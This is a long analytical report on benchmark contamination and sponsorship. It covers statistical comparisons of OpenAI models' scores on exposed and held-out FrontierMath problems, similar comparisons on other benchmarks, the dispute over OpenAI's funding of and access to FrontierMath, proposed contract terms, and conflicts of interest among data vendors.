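In Tier 4 the model did much better on the problems OpenAI had never been given, solving 11 of 20, compared with 7 of the other 28. Whether this difference is statistically significant depends on the method. The same normal approximation gives p = 0.03, below the usual threshold of 0.05, but it is unreliable for groups this small. Fisher's exact test, which counts every way of dividing the 18 solved problems between the two groups, gives p = 0.07.

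Two earlier OpenAI models also solved a larger share of the held-out problems than of the exposed ones. According to Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4*, GPT-5.2 Pro solved five of the 28 exposed problems (18%) and ten of the 20 held-out ones (50%). Fisher's test gives p = 0.03 for that difference. GPT-5 Pro solved eight problems in at least one of two runs, and Epoch AI reports that five of them were held out.

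These results are not independent, because the models tend to solve the same problems. GPT-5.2 Pro solved 11 of the 13 Tier 4 problems that any earlier model had solved. Still, having the solutions can hardly have made OpenAI's models worse at those problems. More likely, the 20 held-out problems are easier for AI models or have fewer faulty answer keys.

Epoch AI concluded from GPT-5.2 Pro's result that there was "no evidence of over-fitting". That is accurate, but the result is so lopsided that the two groups of problems may not be comparable. If the held-out problems are much easier, a real advantage on the others could go undetected.

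Faulty keys make the result for Tiers 1 to 3 harder to interpret too, since Epoch AI published it three months before correcting the benchmark. Suppose GPT-5.4 Pro solved 87% of the sound problems in both groups and never matched a faulty key. It would then score 52% on the exposed problems if 40% of them were faulty, and 42% on the held-out problems if 52% of them were faulty. That requires only about six more faulty problems among the 53 held-out ones than there would be at the exposed group's rate. Epoch AI's change log for the corrected version does not show how many of the corrected problems were held out.

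### How large an advantage the test can find

A result that is not statistically significant means little if the test could not have found a realistic advantage in the first place. Researchers usually want at least an 80% chance of detecting a real effect, known as 80% power. With the usual 5% threshold, this requires a true gap of about 2.8 standard errors. For Tiers 1 to 3, that is

2.8 × 7.6 = 21 points.

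If OpenAI's access raised its model's score by ten points, this comparison had only about a one in four chance of detecting the effect. The table gives the smallest gap that different divisions of the questions would detect with 80% power, assuming the model scores about 50%.

| Exposed items | Held-out items | Smallest detectable gap |
|---|---|---|
| 28 | 20 | 41 points |
| 237 | 53 | 21 points |
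| 145 | 145 | 16 points |
| 500 | 500 | 9 points |
| 2,500 | 500 | 7 points |

The size of the held-out group is the main limit on how small a gap an organiser can detect. Even with unlimited exposed problems, an organiser with 53 held-out ones could reliably detect only gaps of about 19 points or more. Detecting a ten-point gap would take about 390 problems in each group, or about 780 altogether, which is more than twice as many as FrontierMath has.

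Running the model several times helps a little. GPT-5 Pro solved six Tier 4 problems in each of its two runs, but not the same six. Averaging over more runs would reduce this variation, but not the effect of chance in how the problems were divided into groups.

A better remedy is to run models from companies that had access to neither group of problems and subtract their gap from the OpenAI model's. In an invented example, an OpenAI model scores 60% on the exposed problems and 50% on the held-out ones, while a rival model scores 55% and 52%. Subtracting the rival's three-point gap from the OpenAI model's ten-point gap leaves seven points to explain. Because both models faced the same problems, the subtraction removes most of the effect of unequal difficulty and faulty answer keys. The three Epoch AI announcements give separate scores for the two groups only for OpenAI's models, although Epoch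 AI has run many other models on the same problems.

### What the FrontierMath result rules out

The 95% confidence interval for the gap in Tiers 1 to 3 runs from about −4 to +25 points. GPT-5.4 Pro scored 52% on the 237 questions, which rules out the crudest form of cheating, because a model that had memorised their solutions would have scored close to 100%.

The comparison does not rule out an advantage of a few points, or even 20. If OpenAI's access caused the entire ten-point gap, the model would have scored about 42% without that access, instead of 50%.

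Another, more basic limitation of the comparison for Tiers 1 to 3 is that it gives little evidence of whether having the questions helped OpenAI, though it does test whether having Epoch AI's solutions did. OpenAI had the questions in the held-out group too, so it could have worked out the missing solutions itself or used the questions to see which areas of mathematics to concentrate on. Either would raise the score on both groups and might leave no gap between them.

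Tier 4 is better designed in this respect, because Epoch AI withholds both the questions and the solutions for its 20 held-out problems, except when it sends the questions to a model during a test. But that group is tiny and probably easier than the other. The same model also has a gap of +10 points in one tier and −30 in the other. Chance would produce a difference that large only about once in 80 comparisons, so the split in at least one tier is probably uneven.

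### A private copy of a public test

Researchers can also test for an unfair advantage on an old public benchmark by commissioning new questions to match it. *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (Zhang, Da and colleagues, 2024) does this for GSM8k, a set of school arithmetic problems that OpenAI published in 2021. Its matching set, GSM1k, has 1,205 problems, all written by people without help from language models.

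Several checks suggest that GSM1k is about as hard as GSM8k. The two tests were matched on the estimated number of steps in the solutions and the size of the answers. When people had to pick the one GSM1k problem out of a group of five, they succeeded 21.8% of the time, against 20% by chance. In 15 minutes, people solved an average of 4.07 GSM8k problems and 4.36 GSM1k problems, so the new test was if anything slightly easier. Two language models trained before GSM8k appeared also did about equally well on both.

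Some models scored up to 8 percentage points lower on the new test. (*NitiBench+*, discussed below, cites 13%, a figure from an earlier version of the study.) Almost every model in the Phi and Mistral families did worse on it, which is stronger evidence of an unfair advantage than a drop in a single model's score. The leading models of the time showed little or no drop. Each test had over a thousand questions, so the standard error of the gap is only about 1.6 points for a model that scores 80%. The study could therefore detect much smaller advantages than FrontierMath's held-out set can.

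A model's score could also drop even if the model was able to reason. Phi-2 lost 6 points but solved more than half of the new problems. The models in this study are long out of date, but few later comparisons have checked the difficulty of both groups of problems as thoroughly.

### Recent public and private scores

A model's ratings on public and private questions can differ even when nobody has had access to either set. Patel, Rezende and McClain (2026) split the 820 problems in *GIM*, a test of everyday reasoning from Meta, into 615 for release and 205 to keep private, and tested the models before publishing any of the problems. GIM rates models on an ability scale on which the weakest and strongest are about 3 units apart. The median gap between a model's ratings on the two sets was 0.13 units, and one in twenty gaps was larger than about 0.45.

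Patel and colleagues plan to investigate any future model whose gap between the two groups is more than twice the gap's standard error. This rule may be too strict. The confidence intervals on their main results are about ±0.05, which implies a standard error of roughly 0.06 for the gap. Twice that is 0.12, which is less than the median gap they found. Unless they use a larger standard error, the rule would have flagged more than half of the models, even though none of them had seen the test.

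*MCP-Atlas* (Bandi, Dumitru and colleagues, 2026) tests how well AI agents use software tools. It randomly divides 1,000 tasks into a public half and a private half. Of the 20 models tested on both, all but one did better on the public half. The public score minus the private score ranged from −0.8 to +9.6 points.

| Developer | Average gap |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | +8.4 points |
| Google | +5.2 points |
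| Anthropic | +4.8 points |
| Open-source models | +3.8 points |

OpenAI's average gap looks large compared with the standard error, which is about 2.9 points for a model that scores 70%. But nearly every model had a positive gap, which suggests that the public half happened to be easier. The more interesting comparison is with the other averages, which OpenAI's exceeds by 3 to 5 points. OpenAI's models may have benefited from exposure, or they may be especially good at some kind of task that is more common in the public half. Bandi and colleagues treat the gaps as a reason to look more closely, not as evidence of contamination, which seems right.

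Other benchmarks report only how similar the public and private results are. *GreekMMLU* (2026), a Greek test covering many subjects, reports a correlation of about 0.99 between the two. This is good evidence that the private questions measure the same thing as the public ones, but weak evidence against contamination, because the correlation would be just as high if every model gained ten points on the public questions.

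*Pass or Fail?* (2026) compares models on two sets of Greek examination questions and finds that their ranking on the private sets closely matches the public ranking. Like a correlation, a ranking can't reveal an unfair advantage that raises every model's public score by the same amount. One of the private sets also has only 64 questions and comes from 2019, so the exam papers may well have been online for years.

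*NitiBench+* (2026), a test of Thai legal knowledge, has a more useful design. Its makers chose public and secret sets that were as alike as possible, and kept another 672 items in reserve in case the secret ones leak. For all 13 models they tried, the score on the secret set was within 0.07 points of the score on the full benchmark. This close match would make a later gap between public and secret scores easier to interpret. But the makers go too far in writing that a model with a much higher public score "has seen the validation split", since a gap can have other causes.

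Humanity's Last Exam has 2,500 public questions, which should be enough for a good comparison with its private set. Scale Labs, which publishes one of the exam's leaderboards, says the private set serves to "periodically measure overfitting", but the organisers do not appear to have published any scores from it. If the private set had 500 questions (an invented number), the comparison would reliably detect a gap of about six percentage points for a model that scores 25%.

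The organisers would first have to deal with errors in the questions, because outsiders have spent almost two years finding mistakes in the public ones but have not checked the private ones in the same way. The first private set would also be a better choice than the second, which consists of late submissions and may differ in difficulty.

### Four explanations for a gap

A company's access to test items can raise its scores in several ways, and held-out items reveal some of them much better than others.

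| Explanation | Score on exposed items | Score on held-out items | Does a gap appear? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model memorised answers | Rises | Stays the same | Yes |
| The developer trained it on similar items | Rises | Usually rises about as much | Usually not |
| The test guided development choices | Rises | Rises less, or not at all | Partly |
| Chance | Rises or falls | Rises or falls | Sometimes, in either direction |

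Chance becomes a bigger problem as an organiser checks more models. If 20 honest models each have a 5% risk of a false alarm, and the risks are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is

1 − 0.95²⁰ = 64%.

The organiser can test the suspicious model again on fresh held-out items. A gap that was due to chance will probably disappear.

Training on similar items is much harder to detect. A company could study the exposed FrontierMath problems and commission thousands of new ones in the same style. If training on these made the model better at all problems of this kind, its exposed and held-out scores would rise together. Whether this is unfair is debatable, because the model may really have become better at mathematics. But its score would no longer be a good guide to how well it does on other kinds of problems.

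*Benchmark Contamination* (2026) describes a related case in which a private test draws on public material. For example, if the writers base private questions on published medical case reports, a model may have learned the reports in training. Holding out some of the questions does not help detect this advantage, because the model has it on all of them.

In an intermediate case, a company may use the exposed items only to decide which version of a model to release. Suppose it tests ten equally good versions on FrontierMath's 237 exposed problems and picks the highest scorer. If each version's score varies independently by chance, the winner's score will overstate its ability by about five percentage points. In practice, the effect would be smaller because the versions would fail many of the same problems. Choosing this way would not raise the held-out score, but the resulting gap would be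 far too small to detect with 53 held-out problems. Any real improvement from the choice would raise both scores.

This kind of selection happens. *NitiBench+* cites an audit of Chatbot Arena, a site where users vote on models' answers. The audit found that AI companies had tested dozens of private versions of their models and published the best result.

Zhang and colleagues tried to separate memory from the other causes by measuring the probability each model assigned to the exact text of the GSM8k questions. Models usually assign a higher probability to text they were trained on. Those that assigned the questions a higher probability tended to have a larger drop on the new test, but the correlation was only 0.36. One of the models with the largest drops assigned the text a fairly low probability. Two others assigned it a high probability and had almost no drop, even though their developers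 had found a few of the questions in the training data. Memory seems to explain part of the drop, and similar training data or the choice of model version may explain some of the rest.

A direct test can be stronger evidence of memorised answers than a gap in scores. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (Qin, Xie and colleagues, 2026) examined base models, which have not yet had their final rounds of training. Some of them reproduced complete questions and reference answers that the researchers had not given them. The study covered 20 benchmarks, and removing credit for leaked items substantially lowered some models' scores and changed their ranking. A developer who builds on a base model that has memorised test questions may gain an advantage without knowing it. However, the method detects only text that a model can be prompted to repeat, so a model may have seen questions that it fails to repeat.

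The errors in FrontierMath allow another direct test, because a model trained on the writers' solutions might reproduce their wrong answers. Epoch AI has re-marked stored responses before, so it probably still has those of later models. It could count how often OpenAI's models gave the old, wrong answers to problems whose solutions OpenAI had, and compare this with the held-out problems and with rival models. A few matches could occur because a model independently made the same kind of mistake as the writer. A dozen matches, all on problems whose solutions OpenAI had, would be much stronger evidence of memorisation than a ten-point gap in the scores.

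## When an AI company pays for the test

OpenAI has most of FrontierMath's solutions because it paid for the problems. Many of the mathematicians who wrote them did not know this, and the public did not find out until six weeks after the launch. The dispute that followed in January 2025 was about secrecy and access more than money, and a different contract could have handled those two issues better.

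### How OpenAI's role became public

The investor Nat Friedman paid for a pilot of the benchmark. Epoch AI approached several possible funders for the full version and reached an agreement with OpenAI, which ordered 300 problems and supplied money and technical expertise.

Under the agreement, Epoch AI needed OpenAI's permission to reveal the company's role. Epoch AI asked for it before announcing FrontierMath on 8 November 2024, but OpenAI gave permission only in time for the launch of its o3 model the following month. The November paper therefore did not name OpenAI.

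On 20 December OpenAI announced that o3 had scored 25.2% on FrontierMath, on which no earlier model had scored more than about 2%. The same day, Epoch AI posted the fifth version of its paper, which thanked OpenAI in a footnote for its support, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3*. Epoch AI did not yet mention that OpenAI owned the problems and had access to the solutions.

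In January 2025 a contractor for Epoch AI complained on the forum LessWrong that Epoch AI had still not told writers about OpenAI's role, even after 20 December. By the contractor's account, the writers had signed agreements to keep the problems confidential, and most believed that only Epoch AI would use the problems. Others in the discussion argued that some writers would have refused to work for an AI company, or would have wanted more money than they accepted from a nonprofit.

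Tamay Besiroglu, then Epoch AI's associate director, apologised in a reply. Around the fourth week of January, Epoch AI published the terms of ownership and access. It also disclosed that OpenAI had ordered a second, harder set of problems. These became Tier 4, which Epoch AI finished with help from the Berkeley symposium in May.

### The terms

The agreement on the first 300 problems, as Epoch AI and Besiroglu described it in January 2025, came to this:

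| Matter | Term |
|---|---|
| Ownership | OpenAI owns all 300 problems |
| Questions | OpenAI receives all of them |
| Solutions | OpenAI receives all except 50 |
| Testing | Epoch AI may test any company's models and publish the results |
| Sharing | Epoch AI needs OpenAI's written permission to give the problems to anyone else |
| Publicity | Epoch AI needed OpenAI's permission to name it as the sponsor |
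| Training | OpenAI promised orally not to train models on the problems |

The right to test and publish is the most valuable of these terms for readers. Epoch AI used it in April 2025, when it published a score for o3 that was less than half the one OpenAI had announced. A sponsor with a veto might have kept that result from the public.

The rule on sharing favours OpenAI. Its staff can study the problems at leisure, while a rival company sees only what Epoch AI sends to its models during a test. Epoch AI also needs OpenAI's agreement to show the problems to an outside auditor, or to publish them once they are no longer useful.

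Several people urged Epoch AI to get the promise about training in writing. One contributor replied that even a written promise would not reassure him much, because outsiders could not check it and a company's staff may train on data without noticing. He is right that a document would not prevent a breach, but it would make one riskier for the company, because an employee who reported the breach could point to a specific obligation.

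The promise also covers too little. Several critics pointed out in January 2025 that OpenAI could use the scores to guide development without training on any of the problems. A developer probably learns more from running the test on dozens of small or partly trained models than from one official score at the end.

In its published terms, Epoch AI refers only to "solutions", which could mean the full mathematical argument for each problem or just the final answer. A reader asked Besiroglu which of these OpenAI received. The full argument is more useful to a developer, who could use it to judge each step of a model's reasoning.

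### What Epoch AI said about the held-out set

Besiroglu wrote in January that OpenAI had a large share of the problems and solutions but had not seen a held-out set. *'Manipulative and disgraceful': OpenAI's critics seize on math benchmarking scandal* (Meyer, 2025) quotes him as saying that this set "enables us to independently verify model capabilities". A reader would naturally conclude that the set already existed.

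At about the same time, Elliot Glazer, Epoch AI's lead mathematician, wrote that his team was still developing the held-out set. In its clarification a few days later, Epoch AI said that it was "finalizing" a set of 50 problems and that OpenAI would receive the questions. Besiroglu's description was wrong about both the timing and OpenAI's access to the questions. He had also reportedly said on 20 December that the held-out set had independent funding, but the clarification lists it among the problems that OpenAI commissioned and owns.

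The difference mattered because nobody outside OpenAI had checked o3's score. Glazer said that he personally believed the score but that Epoch AI could not vouch for it until it had tested the model on the held-out problems.

Epoch AI has since added a conflict of interest statement to the original announcement by Besiroglu and colleagues. The statement says that Epoch AI chose the 50 withheld solutions at random, but only from those added in an upcoming 2025 version of the benchmark. OpenAI used a version with 180 problems in late 2024, and the February 2025 version had 290 unpublished problems. If the statement refers to the February version, Epoch AI drew the 50 from roughly 110 later additions, which may not resemble the first 180.

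### What it could have told the writers

Epoch AI's statements about what it could tell the writers also seem to conflict. Besiroglu wrote that the contract had prevented Epoch AI from disclosing the source of the money and OpenAI's access to the data. In the clarification, Epoch AI said the contract had not stopped it from telling the writers that an AI company was the sponsor.

Both can be true if Epoch AI was free to mention "an AI company" but not to say which one. This fits Besiroglu's account that some of the mathematicians had heard about the company funding without learning the company's name. In that case, the contract explains why Epoch AI withheld the name, but not why it told only some of the writers that an AI company was paying.

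It is less clear whether Epoch AI could have told the writers that the unnamed sponsor would receive their solutions, though Besiroglu's wording suggests that it could not. The sponsor's access to the solutions was probably the more important fact for many writers, because a company that holds the answers has far more influence on the result than one that only pays for the test. The contract also does not explain why writers would have heard nothing from Epoch AI in the weeks after 20 December, when OpenAI's name was already public.

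### OpenAI's denial

By 21 January, OpenAI had not answered Meyer's question about whether it had used its access in training o3. Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of the AI industry's claims, told Fortune that the company should disclose its business arrangements with Epoch AI and whether it had trained on the material "directly or indirectly". He called the presentation of o3 "manipulative and disgraceful".

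Nat McAleese of OpenAI then denied that the company had used FrontierMath data to guide the development of o1 or o3 "at all". He said that it had not trained on the problems, on anything derived from or inspired by them, or on any data aimed at the benchmark. He said he was confident of this because staff downloaded the problems long after fixing the training data, and looked at o3's results only after choosing which version to announce.

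This denial is more specific than the oral promise, because it also rules out training on similar problems and using the scores to choose a version of the model. The dates make it believable too, since work on the commissioned problems seems to have begun only around September 2024, leaving OpenAI little time to use them before it announced o3 in December.

Outsiders still cannot verify McAleese's statement, which covered only o1 and o3. OpenAI has had the test problems throughout the development of its later models. For one of those, GPT-5.4 Pro, the held-out comparison makes wholesale memorisation very unlikely, but a smaller advantage could easily have gone undetected.

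### Was o3-mini's score 32% or 11%?

A second disagreement began on 31 January 2025, when OpenAI (2025) released a smaller model, o3-mini. OpenAI reported that at its high reasoning setting, and with access to Python, the model solved more than 32% of FrontierMath on the first attempt, including more than 28% of the Tier 3 problems. It called these numbers provisional. Epoch AI tested the model at the same setting and got 11%.

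Epoch AI said it had not been involved in OpenAI's tests and offered three possible reasons for the gap. OpenAI might have used better supporting software, allowed more computing time, or tested on a different set of problems. The problem sets did differ, since OpenAI used the 180-problem version and Epoch AI used the 290-problem one.

The change of version cannot explain the whole gap, however. A score of just over 32% on 180 problems means at least 58 correct answers. Suppose that all 180 were still in the later version and that o3-mini failed every one of the 110 new problems. It would then have scored

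58 / 290 = 20%.

Epoch AI's 11% corresponds to about 32 correct answers, so o3-mini must have solved at least 26 problems in OpenAI's test that it did not solve in Epoch AI's. Epoch AI later published ten of the 300 problems, but even if o3-mini had solved all ten in OpenAI's test, 16 would remain unexplained.

Elicitation, meaning the prompts, tools and computing budget, probably accounts for most of them. The length of the reasoning is a more likely explanation than Python, which can't be the reason by itself because Epoch AI's set-up also let the model run code. Glazer, who had the model's reasoning from the high-scoring run, said that it was extremely long and that the model often used the extra length to catch its own mistakes. At the time, Epoch AI's standard set-up seems to have stopped a model at about 100,000 tokens (word fragments). Epoch AI raised the limit tenfold in November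 2025 because newer models kept reaching it.

The effect of OpenAI's access is harder to assess. If o3-mini had memorised the solutions, it should have recalled many of them in Epoch AI's test too, unless OpenAI had tested a different internal version. The released model's low score is therefore some evidence against memorisation. But access could also have helped OpenAI get better results from the same model. Only a company that has the problems can try several prompts and pieces of supporting software on them, keep the combination that scores best, and report that score. The gain would then come from the set-up, which is not part of the released model. There is no evidence that OpenAI did this.

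For someone deciding whether to use o3-mini, 11% was the more useful number, because Glazer said there was no publicly available way to get the higher performance. The 32% is better evidence of what the model could do with a very large budget. OpenAI could have avoided some confusion by stating the budget next to the score.

The o3 model had also changed. Wenda Zhou, a member of OpenAI's technical staff, said the company had made the released version cheaper to run and more useful in general than the December version, according to Candid.Technology's *OpenAI’s o3 model scores lower than initially promised*.

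### Other ways to pay for a test

Commissioning an outside body is only one way for a company to fund a benchmark, and there are several that involve no AI company.

| Arrangement | Example | Who has the unpublished items or checking programs | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| A company builds the test itself | GDPval, HealthBench | The company | It chooses both the tasks and the marking |
| A company commissions an outside body | FrontierMath, Tiers 1 to 4 | The organiser and the sponsor | Rivals do not get the same access |
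| The organiser sells access to anyone | FrontierMath: Open Problems | The organiser and any buyer | Buyers can practise more than others |
| A foundation pays | Pilot of Open Problems | Usually only the organiser | The grant may not cover later upkeep |
| A single author does the work | AusClinBench | The author | Little money for independent review |

Readers are unlikely to mistake OpenAI's GDPval and HealthBench for independent tests, so these tests damage trust less than a hidden sponsorship does. But a company that writes its own test may choose tasks its models are good at, even unintentionally, and it decides when to publish the results.

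Companies also pay Epoch AI to test particular models. In July 2025 xAI paid it to test Grok 4 and supplied computing credits. Epoch AI says that it signed no confidentiality agreement and kept full editorial control. It published a Tier 4 score of 2%, or one problem out of 48, and noted that technical errors had affected eight of the problems. The score was not flattering to xAI, though one case is little evidence about paid evaluations in general.

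Foundations are Epoch AI's main source of money. Epoch AI's *Funders* lists about $47.8 million since 2022 from the grant-maker Coefficient Giving alone, including $70,000 in March 2025 for improvements to FrontierMath. Schmidt Sciences, another philanthropic organisation, paid for the pilot of Open Problems. Grant-makers have their own priorities, but they don't usually have a model being tested.

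By the time OpenAI commissioned FrontierMath, Coefficient Giving had already given Epoch AI about $13.2 million. The outside estimate of FrontierMath's cost, corrected for the number of problems, was $190,000 to $1.14 million, or 1% to 9% of that sum. This suggests that Epoch AI might have been able to pay for the first 300 problems from grants, leaving less for its other research. But most of the money was probably already committed to staff, and Epoch AI looked for other funders first.

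The same list includes public bodies, such as the EU's AI Office and the British science ministry, but for consultations rather than a benchmark. A government could require equal treatment of all the companies tested, but it may also want tests that serve its own policies or that it can keep secret.

Epoch AI is the sole owner of Open Problems and sells access to its checking programs to anyone. This is fairer than the original FrontierMath deal, because every company can buy on the same terms and there is no answer key to hand over. By July 2026, Epoch AI had sold access only to OpenAI. A buyer can check thousands of attempts on its own computers, while someone without access has to e-mail a solution to Epoch AI and wait. This advantage is smaller than having the answers, but it still matters for problems that a model might solve only once in many tries.

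FrontierMath Erdős leaves a sponsor with even less to gain, because Epoch AI uses public conjectures and anyone can check a proof in Lean. This works only for mathematics that can be stated formally, so it would not work for testing medical advice.

Competing AI companies could also pay for a test jointly, which would give each a reason to object if another got special access. OpenAI, Anthropic and the Simons Foundation have pooled money in this way, though not for a benchmark. In October 2026 they announced $15 million in combined funding and resources for mathematicians who evaluate AI-produced research, with $5 million from OpenAI, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Pledges $5 Million for Mathematicians Reviewing AI Research* (2026).

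### Is company money worth taking?

There are strong practical reasons to take company money. Expert-written tests can easily cost over half a million dollars, which AI companies can afford more easily than most research institutes. Their staff also know which weaknesses of current models are worth testing. Epoch AI adds that working with industry sponsors makes a benchmark matter more to the field. OpenAI, for example, featured FrontierMath when it launched o3 and o3-mini. Its *GPT-6 Astra* reports a score of 98% on Tier 4, which would mean that the model missed only one of the 41 private problems.

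Besiroglu also argued that AI companies benefit from having tests their models have not been trained on. A company that trains on its best mathematics test can no longer tell whether its next model is better at mathematics. This gives a company good reason not to train on a test it uses for research, but a company that also wants to impress customers and investors has a competing reason to train on it.

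In *A Harsh Lesson About the World of Tech*, the economist Paul Romer disputes Glazer's view that OpenAI had no incentive to lie about its score. He argues that a scientist whose lie is discovered loses their career, whereas in a market where one company may win nearly everything, a false claim only has to go undetected until the company has an unbeatable lead.

Romer offers no evidence that OpenAI lied, and the gap between the two o3 scores could have an innocent explanation. But his point about timing applies even if the company is honest. Epoch AI published its own, lower score almost four months after OpenAI reported 25.2%, and most people who heard OpenAI's score probably never heard about Epoch AI's.

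He also calls the 50-problem held-out set an illusion, because a company that has the questions can pay mathematicians to solve them. The cost would certainly not stop OpenAI. If each problem took a specialist 20 hours at $90 an hour, all 50 solutions would cost

50 × 20 × $90 = $90,000.

So the set protects against the use of Epoch AI's solutions, but not against a sponsor determined to cheat. Romer was sure that OpenAI would not let Glazer assess o3 independently, but Epoch AI published an independent assessment three months later, though OpenAI had seen the questions. For Tier 4, Epoch AI then withheld 20 problems completely, which is much closer to what Romer wanted.

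Some contributors objected for a different reason. They had hoped their problems would warn the public about dangerous progress, and they feared OpenAI would use them to speed it up. Whether this harm outweighs the benefit of better public information depends on how much one good test speeds up a company's research, which nobody in the dispute could measure. But the choice belonged to the writers, who could not make it without knowing who the sponsor was.

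An organiser may also come to depend on an AI company's money. Epoch AI lists three pieces of work for OpenAI: the original benchmark, the checking programs for Open Problems, and a "FrontierMath Data Audit" in 2026. OpenAI therefore seems to have paid for at least part of the audit behind the June 2026 corrections. The corrections did not obviously favour OpenAI's models, but an organiser should disclose who paid for a correction when announcing it. Epoch AI does not do this in its change log for the new version.

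On balance, the money did less harm in this case than the secrecy and the exclusive access, and a sponsorship needs neither. OpenAI accepted 20 fully withheld problems in Tier 4 and bought access to Open Problems without owning it, so at least one company will pay for tests on terms less favourable to itself. An organiser with other sources of income is well placed to insist on such terms.

### What the contract should settle

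Most of the trouble over FrontierMath came from points that the two sides had left open, agreed only orally or kept secret. A contract for a similar test should cover at least the following:

- Disclosure: the organiser may name the sponsor and describe its access to every writer before the work starts, and to the public in the first announcement.
- Access: the contract lists which questions, answers and worked solutions the sponsor will receive, and when. The organiser chooses the held-out items at random from the finished test, before the sponsor receives anything.
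- Permitted use: the sponsor agrees in writing not to train on the items, order imitations of them, or use them to choose between versions of a model. If it may run the test internally, it keeps a record of every run.
- Publication: the organiser may test any model and publish the result without approval, as Epoch AI can.
- The sponsor's own scores: when the sponsor advertises a score, it states the version of the test, the version of the model, the tools, the computing budget and the number of attempts.
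- Outside checks: the organiser may show the items to independent reviewers who sign a confidentiality agreement, without asking the sponsor each time.
- Corrections: the organiser decides what counts as an error and discloses who paid for the repair.
- Retirement: the organiser may publish the items after a fixed date, or once the best models solve nearly all of them.

The clause on retiring a test is easy to forget when the test is new and models solve 2% of it. Fable 5 scored 87% on Tiers 1 to 3 in June 2026, so those problems are already losing their value as a test. If Epoch AI published them, mathematicians could check the corrected answers and see what kind of problem the models can solve. Under the terms it disclosed in 2025, Epoch AI would need OpenAI's written permission to publish the problems OpenAI commissioned.

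The access clause is the hardest to negotiate, because access may be what the sponsor is paying for. A reasonable compromise is for the organiser to keep the test to itself and give the sponsor a separate practice set by the same writers, which the sponsor could study freely. Writing the extra questions would add to the cost, but the sponsor would get most of the legitimate benefit of access.

### What Epoch AI discloses now

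Epoch AI now says on FrontierMath's front page that OpenAI supports the project. On the results pages, it says that OpenAI has exclusive access to "a subset of the benchmark" and links to its conflict of interest statement. It has also promised to tell all future contributors about industry funding and access before they take part.

Epoch AI made its fullest disclosure in March 2026, when it published GPT-5.4's results. It said that it had tested the model before release, and it stated exactly how many questions and solutions OpenAI had, alongside separate scores for the held-out problems.

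These numbers are much more informative than the notice on the results pages. For Tiers 1 to 3, the "subset" was every question and 82% of the solutions, which few readers would guess from the word. The June 2026 revision then removed some problems, and the notice on the new results page does not give updated counts, which would take only one sentence to add.

Epoch AI's list of funders similarly omits the amounts for its paid work, though it includes them for nearly every large donation. Readers can see that OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Anthropic have all been clients, but not how much of Epoch AI's income comes from each. Epoch AI says that most of its funding comes from grants and donations, and that it tries to charge at least as much as industry consultants would. It also discloses that it invests part of its funds in AI and semiconductor stocks.

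## When the test maker also sells to AI companies

Epoch AI earns part of its income by testing models for AI companies. Data vendors such as Scale AI, Surge AI and Mercor depend far more heavily on these companies. They sell developers expert-written examples, marking criteria and judgements for training models, and they also publish tests that rank the finished models.

Surge AI wrote the school arithmetic problems in GSM8k for OpenAI, both to train language models and to measure their reasoning. Researchers at Scale AI, Surge's competitor, later wrote GSM1k, a matching set that exposed an unfair advantage some models had on GSM8k.

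### Who owns the vendors and who buys from them

Meta paid $14.3 billion for 49% of Scale AI in June 2025, according to Fortune's *OpenAI is phasing out Scale AI work following startup's Meta deal* (2025). It also hired Scale's founder and chief executive, Alexandr Wang, to lead a new AI unit. *Meta Befriends Scale AI* reports that the shares carry no votes, so Meta cannot use them to control Scale, but it still profits when Scale does well. Wang is also among those Phan and colleagues credit for Humanity's Last Exam, which ranks Meta's competitors. The organisers had finished the exam before the deal.

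Google had planned to spend $200 million with Scale in 2025 but then wanted to cut that sharply, according to heise online's *After Meta entry*. Forbes' *Inside Scale AI's Business After Meta's Bombshell $14 Billion Deal* (2026) puts Scale's revenue for the previous year at $870 million, so Google's planned spending equaled 23% of that. The whole prize pool for Humanity's Last Exam was $500,000, so a vendor has far more to lose from an unhappy customer than it spends on a test.

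OpenAI had already begun winding down its work with Scale. These customers mainly worried that Meta would find out what they were training, not that Scale's tests would become unfair. Competing vendors still saw an opportunity. The head of Turing, one of those vendors, said that AI companies needed "truly neutral partners", as VnExpress' *How Meta's $14.3B Scale AI investment triggers shake-up* reports.

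Scale has since turned towards ordinary businesses and governments. *Scale AI names ex-Google Cloud COO Francis deSouza as CEO* (Dina, 2026) reports that its applications business should overtake its data business within 18 months. In December 2026 Scale cut dozens of jobs from the team that works for AI developers. *Meta-Backed Scale AI Cuts Dozens of Frontier Data Jobs in Fresh Restructuring* (Faisal, 2026) still lists OpenAI and Google among the team's customers, so the break may not have been complete.

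Surge has a wider range of customers. The encyclopedia article *Surge AI* lists OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Anthropic as customers and puts the company's 2024 revenue at $1.2 billion. A recruiting firm's guide, *Top 10 data annotators for AI labs*, describes Surge as self-funded and Mercor as valued at $10 billion.

| Vendor | Owner | Developers that buy or have bought from it | Some of its tests |
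|---|---|---|---|
| Scale AI | Meta (49%, non-voting) and others | Google, OpenAI, Meta | Humanity's Last Exam (with the Center for AI Safety), PRBench, MCP-Atlas |
| Surge AI | Private, self-funded | OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Meta, Anthropic | DAYJOB, GDP.pdf, Riemann-bench |
| Mercor | Private, with outside investors | OpenAI, Meta | APEX-Agents |

### How a customer could gain

A vendor could design a test around what its customers' models do well, and Bansal and Maini (2025) point out in *Peeking Behind Closed Doors* that any company selling both training data and evaluation has an incentive to do so. The vendor could simply choose the scoring rule after seeing the results. In an invented example, model A meets 90% of the marking criteria on every task, while model B meets all of them on a tenth of the tasks and 60% on the rest, an average of 64%. Model A wins on average score, but if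 only an almost perfect response counts as a pass, model B wins because it passes 10% of the tasks and model A passes none.

A vendor that supplies nearly every leading AI developer has more reason to show that all their models still fail than to favour one of them, because it sells data meant to improve the models. In a post about GDP.pdf, its test of work with professional documents, Surge AI stresses that every leading model scored under 30% when the test came out. It ends the post by inviting AI companies to commission tests in their own fields. Esposito and Zhang (2026), in *The Benchmark Ceiling*, argue that the hardest tests depend on scarce, elite human judgement. That is plausible, but Esposito is chief economist of micro1, a data vendor that sells access to such judgement. The incentive to show that models fail would make a vendor's tests look harder than the real job without changing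 how the models rank.

Training data can also resemble the test. Surge AI measured how much this helps using ComplexConstraints, its test of whether a model can follow instructions that depend on each other. It trained a small open-weight model, Qwen3-4B, on a companion set of 1,000 expert-written rubrics. Surge reports that the share of criteria the model met on similar tasks not used in training rose from 57.9% to 73.4%, almost level with a model about 60 times its size.

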